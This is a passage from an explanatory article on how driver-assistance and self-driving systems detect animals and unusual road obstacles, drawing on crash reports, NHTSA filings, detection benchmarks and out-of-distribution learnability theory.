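Other manuals rule animals out or don't mention them. According to Mazda's *Advanced Smart City Brake Support (Advanced SCBS)*, the system responds to a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian, but not to walls, two-wheeled vehicles or animals. *Collision Mitigation Braking System*, from the manual for the 2016 Acura MDX, lists animals among the system's detection limitations, along with motorcycles and bicycles. Acura belongs to Honda, whose *About Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)*, from a 2026 manual, now lists motorcycles and moving bicycles among the things that can trigger the system, but still doesn't list animals.

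Popular Science's *Volvo XC60 crashes into a 793-pound moose dummy* reports that many carmakers besides Volvo have developed animal detection, so these manuals don't cover the whole market. A buyer would have to check the manual for the particular model.

Independent evidence is scarcer than carmakers' claims, and no independent body appears to have published a test of automatic braking with an animal dummy. Engineers use Volvo's moose dummy, made of 116 rubber discs, to design windscreens and roofs that survive an impact, not to test whether the car brakes. A target for braking tests would need to look like an animal to cameras and radar, and it must also be soft because some cars will hit it.

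### Would thermal cameras help?

Thermal cameras work without headlights. The thermal deer detector built by Puppala and colleagues scored 98.8% on pictures from its own collection, but on the road, where vegetation often hid part of the deer, its accuracy fell with distance:

| Distance to the deer | Accuracy in the field test |
|---|---|
| Under 6 metres | 87–98% |
| 6–15 metres | 83–88% |
| 15–21 metres | 70–83% |
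| 24–30 metres | 65–75% |
| Over 30 metres | Variable |

Processing usually takes less than a tenth of a second from image to warning. The difficulty is range, since 30 metres is less than half the distance a car needs to stop from 100 km/h. If range grows in proportion to the number of pixels across the image, reaching 69 metres would take a camera of about 590 by 440 pixels instead of 256 by 192. More expensive thermal cameras already exceed that resolution. Thermal cameras also have to be mounted outside the cabin, because ordinary car glass blocks the heat radiation they record.

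False alarms are harder to judge. Puppala and colleagues report a false positive rate below 2% at short range in clear, mild weather. Above about 32°C it rose to between 8% and 12%, mostly because of sun-heated rocks beside the road. This may matter little, since deer collisions happen mainly in cooler and darker conditions. But the braking rule uses false activations per kilometre, so these percentages can't be put straight into it. At 100 km/h and 25 images a second, the camera takes 900 images per kilometre. If 2% of them contained a false deer, there would be 18 false detections every kilometre. Requiring a detection to persist over many images would remove most of these, but the car would be closer to a real deer by the time it responded. For now the system only warns drivers, which requires less certainty than braking.

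Training pictures are also scarce. In *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions*, Momoh and Ahmed (2026) tried to make them artificially. They used an image-generating network to turn 514 ordinary photographs of deer, sables and weasels into imitation thermal images. Separately, they expanded a set of 60 real thermal images of six kinds of animal by adding altered copies, such as flipped or blurred ones. The best detector trained on imitation images reached a mean average precision of 96.1%, compared with 98.8% for the best one trained on real images.

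The two figures come from different sets of animals and images, so they don't show how well a detector trained on imitation images would find real deer. The imitation set had only 106 validation images. The real set had few distinct scenes, and if altered copies of the same picture ended up in both training and validation, its score is too high. Momoh and Ahmed did not test their detectors on a road, so the detection range and the rate of false activations are unknown.

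## What have cars on public roads done when they met animals and odd obstacles?

In October 2024, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a deer on a highway at night. The owner's dashcam video shows the deer standing still in the middle of the lane, apparently well lit by the headlights. The owner said that Full Self-Driving was active and that the car did not brake before the impact or stop after it. DeMattia (2024), in *Watch Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Just Flat Out Fail to See a Deer*, notes that the video shows no sign of the driver reacting either.

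The software probably failed to detect the deer, but only Tesla could confirm this. In Popular Science's *Why are 'driverless' cars still hitting things?*, the engineering professor Sayan Mitra suggests that the camera had trouble picking out a small grey deer on grey pavement, in line with the road markings. Mitra and William Riggs, an expert on automated vehicles, both think Tesla may have had too few training images of deer from that angle. These are informed guesses, since neither cites data from the car. The video would look the same if the software had detected the deer but classified it as a shadow. A general tendency to brake too little is an unlikely explanation, because the owner also complained of about a dozen false stops a day.

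### Dogs, a cat, a duck and another deer

In 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco (Fortune, 2023). According to a Reddit discussion summarised in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2025), the software had detected the dog, but neither the car nor its safety driver braked. Popular Science reported that the car didn't detect the dog fast enough. Both accounts could be true if the software detected the dog late. Otherwise, it may have given the dog an unhelpful label or forecast its path badly. Waymo's spokesperson said the dog's path made the collision hard to avoid, but that doesn't establish which of these happened.

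The two best-known cases since then are even harder to classify. A Waymo robotaxi killed a popular shop cat in San Francisco in 2025, and an Avride test car killed a mother duck near a park lake in Austin in spring 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs*, quotes a resident who said that the Avride car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and that the person in the driver's seat had no hands on the wheel. The resident also said the car ran a stop sign, which Avride denied after checking its data. The company kept its cars off the roads around the lake while it investigated.

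Avride's software may have missed the duck, or detected it and driven on. Driving on can be deliberate, because braking hard for a small animal puts people at risk. Tran and colleagues cite a German ethics code under which automated cars must accept harm to animals if that prevents injury to people. Landymore doesn't say what the software detected in the cat's case.

More recently, in May 2026, a driverless Waymo carrying a passenger hit a deer in Burlingame, California, at about 1 a.m. while travelling at 48 mph (77 km/h). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-15249* (2026), the deer ran into the road from the right and entered the car's lane. Nobody reported an injury, but the car had to be towed.

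Waymo didn't report whether the car detected the deer or braked, though it has mentioned braking in some other reports. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663* (2026), a Waymo travelling at 49 mph in Texas slowed for a raccoon but still hit it, and in NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002* (2026), another slowed for a domestic animal in Los Angeles. The Burlingame car may not have slowed, but an omission from a short narrative is weak evidence. Braking might not have prevented the collision. A car travelling at 48 mph needs about 44 metres to stop if it responds in half a second and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, and the deer may have entered the lane much closer than that.

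In other cases, something hid the animal until the last moment. One animal came through a gap in a queue of stopped cars in Tempe, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9822* (2025), and another came from behind a parked vehicle in Austin, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11840* (2025). A better classifier can't help with an animal the sensors can't detect, but a planner can slow the car where one might appear.

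### Why the car's display is a poor guide

The University of Sydney study by Tran and colleagues is the broadest collection of such encounters, and it covers drones and delivery robots as well as cars. They reviewed 45 research articles, 39 YouTube videos and 11 Reddit discussions, and interviewed eight experts. Only nine of the articles were empirical studies of how animals and these machines interact, such as studies of drones near wildlife and of robotic mowers that injure hedgehogs.

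Fifteen of the videos showed road vehicles, mainly Teslas and Waymos, and successful detections outnumbered failures. Several Teslas using Full Self-Driving slowed, braked or changed course for deer, bears or smaller animals. Two videos showed Teslas hitting deer that were standing still at night, and one of them may show the 2024 crash. One Tesla driver reported taking over because the system had failed to detect two dogs at the roadside.

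Teslas have a screen that shows the objects around the car, and it seems to show which label the software chose. In the videos, the screen showed deer as a small bird, a large cat or a pedestrian. AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot Misidentified On-Road Horse-Drawn Carriage* (2022) records a similar example, which a Twitter user shared in 2022. The user called it a good illustration of how networks struggle with out-of-distribution inputs.

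But the planner may not use what the screen shows. A display has a limited set of pictures, so if it has none for deer, the software has to draw something else or nothing, even if another part of the system has recognised the deer. The display may also have its own confidence threshold, to keep doubtful objects from flickering on and off. In a network trained end to end, the named objects may be only a side output.

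In one of the videos, a Tesla steered around a dead animal that never appeared on its screen. The system presumably detected the animal, perhaps as occupied space without a label. The screen could also show an animal correctly while the planner gives it too little weight. A deer drawn as a pedestrian is therefore good evidence that some part of the software mislabelled it or had no picture for it, but it doesn't show what path the planner expected the deer to take.

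To classify a crash reliably, investigators need the car's internal log of detections, labels, forecasts and plans, like the one they obtained after the Tempe crash. Even a correct label might be too broad to predict how an animal will move if it only says "animal". One of the experts Tran and colleagues interviewed said that kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts while cassowaries tend to follow set paths.

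### Poles, chains and a pedestrian under the car

Recall filings sometimes give more detail about the cause. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Self Drive News lists the conditions for the fault, which affected 672 vehicles:

- The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge there.
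- The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else nearby for the car to react to.

None of the four outcomes for the deer fits this crash. The software had detected the pole well enough to score it, and a pole is easy to forecast because it doesn't move. But the software misjudged how much harm hitting the pole would do. A car could hit a deer for the same reason if its software gave the deer the score of a bush.

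Waymo corrected the score and added the missing road edges to its map, according to The Robot Report. A blog post, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), asks how such a score could have passed code review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only because the car was pulling over into an area that the map treated as safe. If so, the combination of circumstances was rare even though utility poles are common, and a dataset with thousands of labelled poles would not necessarily have exposed the problem.

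Waymo's 2025 recall over chains and gates is less informative because the cause is listed as "NR". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. A year earlier, NHTSA (2024) had opened an inquiry into 22 Waymo incidents, including collisions with stationary objects. A chain may be hard to detect because it is thin. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a chain hanging across a driveway could return very few points. But the software may equally have detected the chains and misjudged them, as it did with the pole.

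In a recall filed in July 2026, Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software could fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A better detector would help only when the software fails to recognise the zone.

The most serious of these crashes involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Its software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was, as it should have after a frontal collision.

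This resembles the second fate, in which the software mistakes something for a familiar kind, except that here it misclassified an event instead of an object. The wrong class again triggered the wrong default behaviour. Riggs told Popular Science that the car had no camera underneath to detect her because nobody had thought of the possibility. Either such a camera or a rule that the car must stay still after any collision with a person until someone has checked might have helped. Engineers could have written that rule without foreseeing this particular accident. Cruise stopped driverless operations the same month.

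### What the records leave out

The videos can't show how often cars fail to detect deer. People upload what they find remarkable, such as a crash or a narrow escape. They are unlikely to upload a video of a car slowing smoothly for a deer on the shoulder, or of a car that fails to detect a deer but passes safely because the deer doesn't move, although the latter may well be the most common kind of failure. Tran and colleagues excluded companies' own videos and staged tests, which removes some advertising but not these biases.

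Federal records are more systematic. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes that happen while automation is in use or shortly afterwards. But the companies write the crash narratives themselves. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, found that nearly all of the narratives about highly automated vehicles contained redactions, and some were blacked out completely. The researchers also had to remove duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.

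Until June 2025, companies operating highly automated vehicles had to report almost any physical contact. The reporting order now has a property damage threshold closer to the one for police reports. A car can kill a cat without causing enough damage to meet that threshold, so a fall in reported animal collisions after that date would not show that cars had become better at avoiding animals.

Crash severity is another poor measure for animals. In notes to its crash data, Waymo (2025) judged that three collisions with small animals had changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. One was a collision at 35 mph with what appeared to be a cat, described in NHTSA's *Report 30270-8120* (2024). The physics is simple. If a car of mass *M* travelling at speed *v* carries along an animal of mass *m* that was standing still, the car slows by

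$$\Delta v = v\,\frac{m}{M+m}$$

Hitting a 5-kilogram cat at 35 mph would slow a 2,200-kilogram car by 0.08 mph. A 60-kilogram deer hit at 48 mph would slow the same car by only 1.3 mph, but it could injure someone by coming through the windscreen.

Driver-assistance records have similar gaps. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further deaths and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. These counts don't show how many of the crashes involved a rare obstacle. Comparing the risk with ordinary driving would also require the number of miles driven with the systems on.

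Missing mileage data also makes it hard to compare companies. In October 2026, Elon Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla robotaxi update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*). Musk runs a competitor, and Waymo's cars can hit more animals simply by driving more miles. A fair comparison needs collisions per mile, but Teoh and colleagues found that only Waymo published the mileage data they needed.

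### Robotaxi crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. Carscoops reported the figures in September in *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

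Independent research by Teoh and colleagues found a similar result. They read the crash narratives for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Injury figures were low partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside.

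Both comparisons leave out freeways, and the study by Teoh and colleagues shows how different the roads were even so:

| Speed limit where the crash happened | Waymo crashes | Human drivers' crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph or less | 48% | 8% |
| 30–40 mph | 45% | 31% |
| 45 mph | 6% | 18% |
| Over 45 mph | 0% | 20% |
| Unknown | 0% | 24% |

The comparison therefore includes almost no encounters with deer on fast, unlit country roads. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

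Waymo's crash totals would be a poor measure of how well its cars avoid animals, even if the cars met animals as often as the average American driver does. The national figures given earlier work out to about 0.015 injuries from animal crashes per million miles, or roughly four in 271 million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes of all kinds, and Waymo had about 182. If Waymo's cars were twice as likely as human drivers to injure someone by hitting an animal, that would add about four injuries, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%.

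Deaths in animal crashes are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars do better than the national average. Such crashes kill about one person per 12 billion miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, Waymo would have to drive about 36 billion miles without such a death, more than 130 times as far as it had driven by June 2026. Those miles would also have to be on roads where its cars meet deer as often as the average American driver does.

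## Can a car avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is?

Many of the failures described so far involve a label that is missing, wrong or unstable. A car could avoid this problem by deciding whether to stop without using a label, since a solid object in its lane is worth avoiding whatever it is. The Tempe crash seems to support this approach, because a prediction based only on Elaine Herzberg's measured movement would have put her in the car's lane.

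When the Tempe findings came out, Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll (2019) wrote on a system safety mailing list, in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, that he had never understood the field's preoccupation with classifying obstacles. He proposed two classes: things that pose a collision hazard, and things a car may hit, which are generally light enough for the wind to carry, such as plastic bags and snow. Finer classes would matter only once cars had to choose between two bad collisions, which he thought was a long way off.

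A system that sorts objects into only two classes has no long tail of rare classes, because deer, carriages and mattresses all belong in the first. But the line between the classes depends mainly on mass, which a car's sensors can't measure. Driscoll himself doubted that software would soon be able to tell a thick streak of blown snow from a hard-packed drift in time to react.

### Measuring what stands above the road

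A stereo camera can detect an obstacle without recognising it. It consists of two cameras side by side, and each point in the scene appears at a slightly different position in the two pictures. This shift, called disparity, is larger for nearer points. An obstacle hides the road behind it, so its top has a larger disparity than the road would have at the same place in the picture. On a flat road the difference is

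$$\Delta = \frac{fB}{d}\cdot\frac{h}{H}$$

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the cameras, *H* their height above the road, *d* the distance to the obstacle and *h* its height. Take a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a gap of 0.3 metres and a camera height of 1.3 metres. At 50 metres, a deer's back one metre above the road gives a difference of 9 pixels, a tyre lying flat gives just under 2, and an object 5 centimetres high gives less than half a pixel.

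So a deer is easy to detect with this method, but small debris is hard. If the software misjudges the road's slope by 0.1 degrees, its estimate of the road's height 50 metres away is off by 9 centimetres, which is more than the height of the smallest object. *HazardNet* (Choe, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a debris detector from NVIDIA, warns that stereo methods tend to produce many false detections because real roads aren't flat and their surfaces look ambiguous.

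Using appearance as well as geometry helps. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) combined a statistical test on stereo images with a network that assigned each pixel to free space, unexpected obstacle or background. The combined system had a detection rate of over 90% at distances up to 50 metres on Lost and Found, a set of staged scenes with small hazards such as lost cargo, some only 5 centimetres high. On a dry road, a car travelling at 83 km/h can stop within 50 metres if it starts braking half a second after detecting something.

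Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CODA*, the collection of road hazards mentioned earlier, used lidar instead of stereo to search unlabelled recordings for rare objects:

1. The software finds the ground and discards the laser points on it.
2. It groups the remaining points into objects. Two neighbouring points belong together if the line between them runs across the laser beams rather than along them. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, points at 40 and 40.1 metres make an angle of 54 degrees with the longer beam, while points at 40 and 45 metres make one of less than 2 degrees.
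3. It discards groups that a camera network recognises as background, such as buildings and vegetation.
4. It discards groups that an ordinary detector recognises as familiar objects.

Li and colleagues tested this method on 309 images of objects that KITTI's annotators had labelled "misc". The method found 45% of the large objects, compared with 8% for a standard camera detector, when a box had to overlap the annotators' box by at least half. When the required overlap was 30%, the figures rose to 64% and 29%. Many of the apparent misses were therefore badly drawn boxes, which matter little to a car that only needs to stop. The method still depends on recognition, because step 3 discards a deer if the camera network mistakes it for a bush.

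### Full and empty space

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates which are full. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents two benchmarks for this task, built from the nuScenes and Waymo recordings. In the nuScenes version, the cubes are 40 centimetres wide and cover the space up to 40 metres from the car in each direction. Each full cube also gets one of 16 named classes or the catch-all class "general object", which would include a deer.

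Tian and colleagues' software builds the labels from lidar because nobody can label cubes by hand from a photograph. It merges scans taken at different moments, fills gaps in the surfaces and traces the laser beams. It labels a cube full if it reflects a beam, empty if beams pass through it, and unobserved if no beam reaches it. Unobserved cubes don't affect the score. A network then learns to reproduce these labels, usually from camera images alone.

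Merging scans works for a moving object only if an annotator has drawn a box around it, because the software uses the box to line up the object's points from different scans. Without a box, the object blurs. Tian and colleagues give running animals as an example of objects that may lack boxes. A deer running at 8 metres per second crosses 20 cubes in a second, so its training label may be blurred if it has no box.

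The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), calculated for each class:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* counts the cubes that the network correctly assigns to the class, *FP* those it wrongly assigns to it, and *FN* those it misses. In the nuScenes version, Tian and colleagues' own network scored 8.1% on general objects and 42.2% on cars. In the Waymo version, it scored 6.3% on general objects and 28.1% on all vehicles. Newer networks do better on both classes, but they still score much lower on general objects. *Gau-Occ* (2026) lists seven camera-based methods that score between 11.7% and 16.9% on the nuScenes catch-all class and between 54.5% and 62.9% on cars.

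These scores may understate how well the networks can avoid obstacles. If a network places an object one cube (40 centimetres) too far away, a car ten cubes long, seen from behind, still scores 82%, but a deer standing side-on and one cube deep scores zero. A network also loses points if it fills the right cubes for a general object but labels them "barrier", although the planner would still have something to avoid.

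Researchers often report a second score that ignores class labels. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CGOcc*, calculate it by merging all 17 occupied classes into one. But the road surface also counts as occupied and can dominate the score. In the open-pit mine data that *UnsOcc* (2026) uses, drivable surface and terrain make up 97.7% of the labels, so a network could miss every small obstacle and hardly lower this score. A more useful measure for the two-class argument would be the share of general-object cubes that the network marks as occupied, under any label.

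Occupancy networks also have trouble with rare examples. Pedestrians make up 0.007% of the mine data, and all five camera-based methods that *UnsOcc* lists score 0.00 on them. Huang and colleagues weight classes differently in training and add a loss averaged over the occupied classes, much like the reweighting described earlier. However, a method can improve the average score and still do worse on important classes. *DualPathOcc* (2026) raised the average over all classes to 37.37%, 0.33 points above the best earlier single-frame method it lists, but scored lower than that method on pedestrians, bicycles and the catch-all class.

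Detection range and camera calibration also limit obstacle avoidance in practice. A car that first detects an obstacle at 40 metres, the edge of the benchmark's grid, can stop in time only if it is travelling at 73 km/h or less. Camera-based methods also usually need precise data on where each camera points. *FDR-Occ* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that they perform much worse when these data are unreliable.

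### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

Anomaly detection works from the other side, by looking for parts of a scene that fit none of the known classes. Many methods calculate a score from the network's ordinary output. One is the energy score, which Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, write as

$$E = T \log \sum_c e^{z_c/T}$$

where *z* is the raw score for each class and *T* is a constant that engineers choose. If *E* is below a threshold, the software flags the input as unfamiliar.

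The earlier example of a deer with raw scores of 3, 2 and 0 shows the advantage. Lowering all three scores by seven left the softmax output unchanged, at 71% cyclist, but with *T* = 1 it reduces the energy score from 3.3 to −3.7. A system that flags energy scores below 1 would catch the deer with the lowered scores but miss the one with the original scores, which is a fairly good match for the network's cyclist class.

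*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests such methods on two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 photographs with 26 kinds of unusual object, including animals, which may appear anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 photographs, some taken at night or in snow, with objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on the road ahead. The obstacle track's stated aim is to find anything on the road that a car can't drive over, familiar or not, which is close to Driscoll's first class.

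In 2025, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, introduced a similar test for lidar. They placed objects such as chairs and a computer monitor on quiet roads and drove towards them. The main score in both tests is a form of average precision, calculated over pixels or laser points. Wizwand's *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a page that collects benchmark results, gives the best scores for the two photograph tracks:

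| Test | Share of scored pixels or points that are anomalous | Best score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, anomaly track | 14% | 96.3 |
| Photographs, obstacle track | 0.3% | 94.2 |
| Lidar (five methods, 2025) | A few hundredths of 1% | 5.2 |

Random guessing would score about the same as the share in the middle column, so part of the difference comes from how rare the anomalies are. The lidar methods also had less data on each object, since most of the objects returned fewer than 50 points on average. But 5.2 is still a poor result. To catch 95% of the anomalous points, the best method also had to flag 58% of the ordinary ones. It compared the outputs of three separately trained networks, which works because the networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar things.

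The high scores on photographs don't show that the problem is solved for cameras. Every picture in the anomaly track contains an anomaly, but a car may drive for hours without encountering one. Scores calculated over pixels also give large objects more weight, so Chan and colleagues added measures that count each object equally.

Results on CODA are much lower for detectors that draw boxes around objects instead of marking pixels. Li and colleagues ignored the labels and measured only the share of unusual objects that each detector boxed, averaged over several thresholds for how closely a box had to overlap the object. The best detector found 12.8%, compared with 40.4% of the objects in the test images from the collection it was trained on. An "open-world" detector, which can label an object "unknown", found 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary detector it was based on. These detectors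 date from 2022 or earlier, and the test is hard by design because, for most of the images, the software that chose the scenes first discarded objects that another detector recognised.

An anomaly detector can also fail without putting the car in danger. In one of Nekrasov and colleagues' examples, the network confidently labels a chair on the road "other-vehicle". This misses the anomaly, but a planner would still avoid the chair, probably leaving more room than necessary. A confident label of "road" would be far worse, because the planner could then drive into the chair.

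### What familiar examples can't teach

In open-set recognition, the software must name the objects on its list and flag everything else as unknown, but it gets no examples of unknown objects in training. Fang and colleagues (a different team from the one that named minority collapse) studied when this is possible.

In their set-up, familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from two separate distributions, and a share α of the system's inputs is unfamiliar. The task is learnable if some training method approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the distributions and whatever α is. They proved that no method can do this without assumptions about the inputs.

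The difficulty is clearest when known and unknown objects can look the same. Suppose a network was trained only on pictures of roadside posts, and in use a fraction α of its inputs show deer while the rest show posts. A certain blurred shape at dusk makes up 10% of the pictures of posts and 30% of the pictures of deer. Calling this shape a post causes errors on 0.3α of all inputs, while calling it unknown causes errors on 0.1(1 − α), so calling it a post is better only if fewer than a quarter of the inputs are deer. Neither α nor the 30% can be estimated from the training pictures, because they contain no deer, and collecting more pictures of posts would not help.

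A second theorem shows that learning can fail even when there is no overlap, if the classifier has limited flexibility, as ordinary neural networks of a fixed size do, and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. No number of training pictures of posts is enough to determine whether a new picture shows an odd post or a deer.

For the standard networks that Fang and colleagues analyse, the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are so many possible pictures that this offers little reassurance. With 256 levels for each colour, the number of possible pictures of 960 by 544 pixels has about 3.8 million digits.

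The task is learnable under some assumptions, such as that every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by at least a fixed amount. A mattress might differ enough for a network trained on vehicles, but a moose might be too similar for one trained on cows. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such close cases open. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved similar limits for the scores that researchers normally use. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability, so that the amount of data needed may depend on which unfamiliar inputs turn up. Several unlearnable cases then become learnable, but some remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap.

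To avoid an unfamiliar object, a car may only need to detect that something sticks up from the road. The theorems don't rule this out, because they are about telling unfamiliar things from familiar ones. The training data has plenty of examples of things that stick up, including cars, posts and pedestrians. With lidar or stereo cameras, engineers can also rely on geometry that holds for objects nobody has seen before. A network that estimates occupancy from single cameras has less of this advantage, since it must infer depth partly from what familiar objects look like.

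### False alarms per kilometre

The benchmarks above score pixels, laser points, boxes or cubes. Their main scores don't give false alarms per kilometre, the figure the braking rule needs.

Choe and colleagues treat false alarms as a central problem. Their detector puts all debris in a single class. They trained one version on 20 computer-made models of debris inserted into real road pictures, then tested it on real objects of other kinds, such as rubbish bags and stuffed animals. It reached a mean average precision of 35.4%. Adding real pictures to the training raised this to 80.5%, but those pictures came from the same staged collection as the test pictures, so the second figure is weaker evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar objects.

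All versions had a false positive rate below 0.06%. If that means 0.06% of images, and the car takes 900 images per kilometre as in the thermal camera example, it could produce up to 0.54 false detections per kilometre, or 540,000 per million kilometres. There would be fewer separate alarms, because successive images often contain the same misleading shadow. But in the earlier braking example, 100 false detections were already slightly too many to justify braking for one deer.

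A second sensor could remove many of them, as in that example. The software could also respond to weak evidence by easing off the accelerator instead of braking.

### A bag, a tyre and two deer

How much a label adds depends on the object:

| Object | Shape and position | Measured velocity | What a label would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag in the lane | In the way | None, or drifting | Perhaps that hitting it is harmless |
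| Tyre in the lane | In the way | None, or rolling | Little |
| Deer standing in the lane | In the way | None | Little, if the car can stop |
| Deer standing beside the lane | Clear of the path | None | That it may leap |

The tyre is the best case for Driscoll's argument. It is about 20 centimetres high when lying flat, and Choe and colleagues consider debris dangerous above 15 centimetres. If it is rolling, its recent velocity is a good predictor of where it will go next. The main risk is that the car doesn't detect it at all, because a flat tyre fills only half the height of a 40-centimetre cube and may be mistaken for part of the road surface.

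A car also doesn't need to identify a deer to avoid it. The Tesla that hit one in October 2024 would have had reason to brake if its software had registered any metre-high object in the lane.

An inflated bag can look as solid as a rock of the same size, and stopping hard for it may be more dangerous than driving through it. Drifting in the wind is a clue that the bag is light, but a light bag caught on the road surface doesn't drift. Recognizing the object as a bag isn't enough to show that it is safe to hit, since a bag full of rubble is a serious hazard. If the next lane is empty, the car can steer around the bag without determining whether it is safe to hit.

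Both measurements suggest that the car can carry on past the deer beside the lane. A planner could allow for a leap without any label by assuming that every object near the road might jump out. The car would then have to pass every mailbox and bin at 32 km/h or less to be able to stop for something that lands 10 metres ahead. To slow down only for the deer, the software must distinguish objects that can move by themselves from those that can't. The label "animal" would be enough, even if the software could not tell a deer from a moose.

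## Will more data, simulation or language-trained models close the gap?

The obvious way to help a car's software tell a deer from a mailbox is to train it on more recordings, which robotaxi fleets collect every day. Engineers can use the existing recordings to estimate how many kinds of hazard are still missing, which partly determines how much more data will help.

### Estimating what the recordings lack

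The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds of event that the data don't yet contain. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

$$M \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of encounters recorded and *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters with unusual objects, and 200 kinds appear once each, about 2% of future encounters will involve a kind that the recordings lack.

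To see why, we can remove one encounter from the recordings at random and treat it as new. Its kind is missing from the rest only if that kind appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such an encounter is 200 in 10,000.

The missing mass shrinks as the fleet drives on, but perhaps very slowly. Suppose the *k*th commonest kind has a probability proportional to *k*<sup>−*a*</sup>. After *N* encounters, the recordings mostly lack the kinds with probabilities below about 1/*N*, which start at a rank proportional to *N*<sup>1/*a*</sup>. Adding up the probabilities from that rank onwards gives a missing mass that falls as *N*<sup>−(1−1/*a*)</sup>:

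| *a* | Effect of ten times the data | Data needed to halve the missing mass | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Cuts it by 37% | 32 times as much | 100,000 times as much |
| 2 | Cuts it by 68% | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |

A company would have to measure *a* for its own roads. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it fails when a fleet moves from San Francisco to West Virginia. And it counts a kind as seen after one example, which is rarely enough for a network to learn it.

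The result also depends on what counts as a kind. A fleet may have recorded 40 deer but only one deer behind a guard rail in the rain. Narrower categories produce more kinds that appear only once, and if every scene counts as its own kind, the missing mass is 100%.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks such combinations are a large part of the problem. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined.

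Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the Powerball jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets will almost certainly miss the outcome that matters most. Koopman doubts that companies will ever collect enough data on rare events for cars to handle everything by themselves.

Koopman defines any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault as a gap in its training. That makes the claim impossible to test and obscures design errors, such as the rule Uber's engineers had written in the Tempe case that "other" objects stay still. Koopman also accepts that a car doesn't need to have seen everything, as long as the remaining risk is tolerable. Waymo's low injury rate on city streets suggests that an incomplete collection of examples can be good enough for some roads.

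### Why a few critical examples get lost

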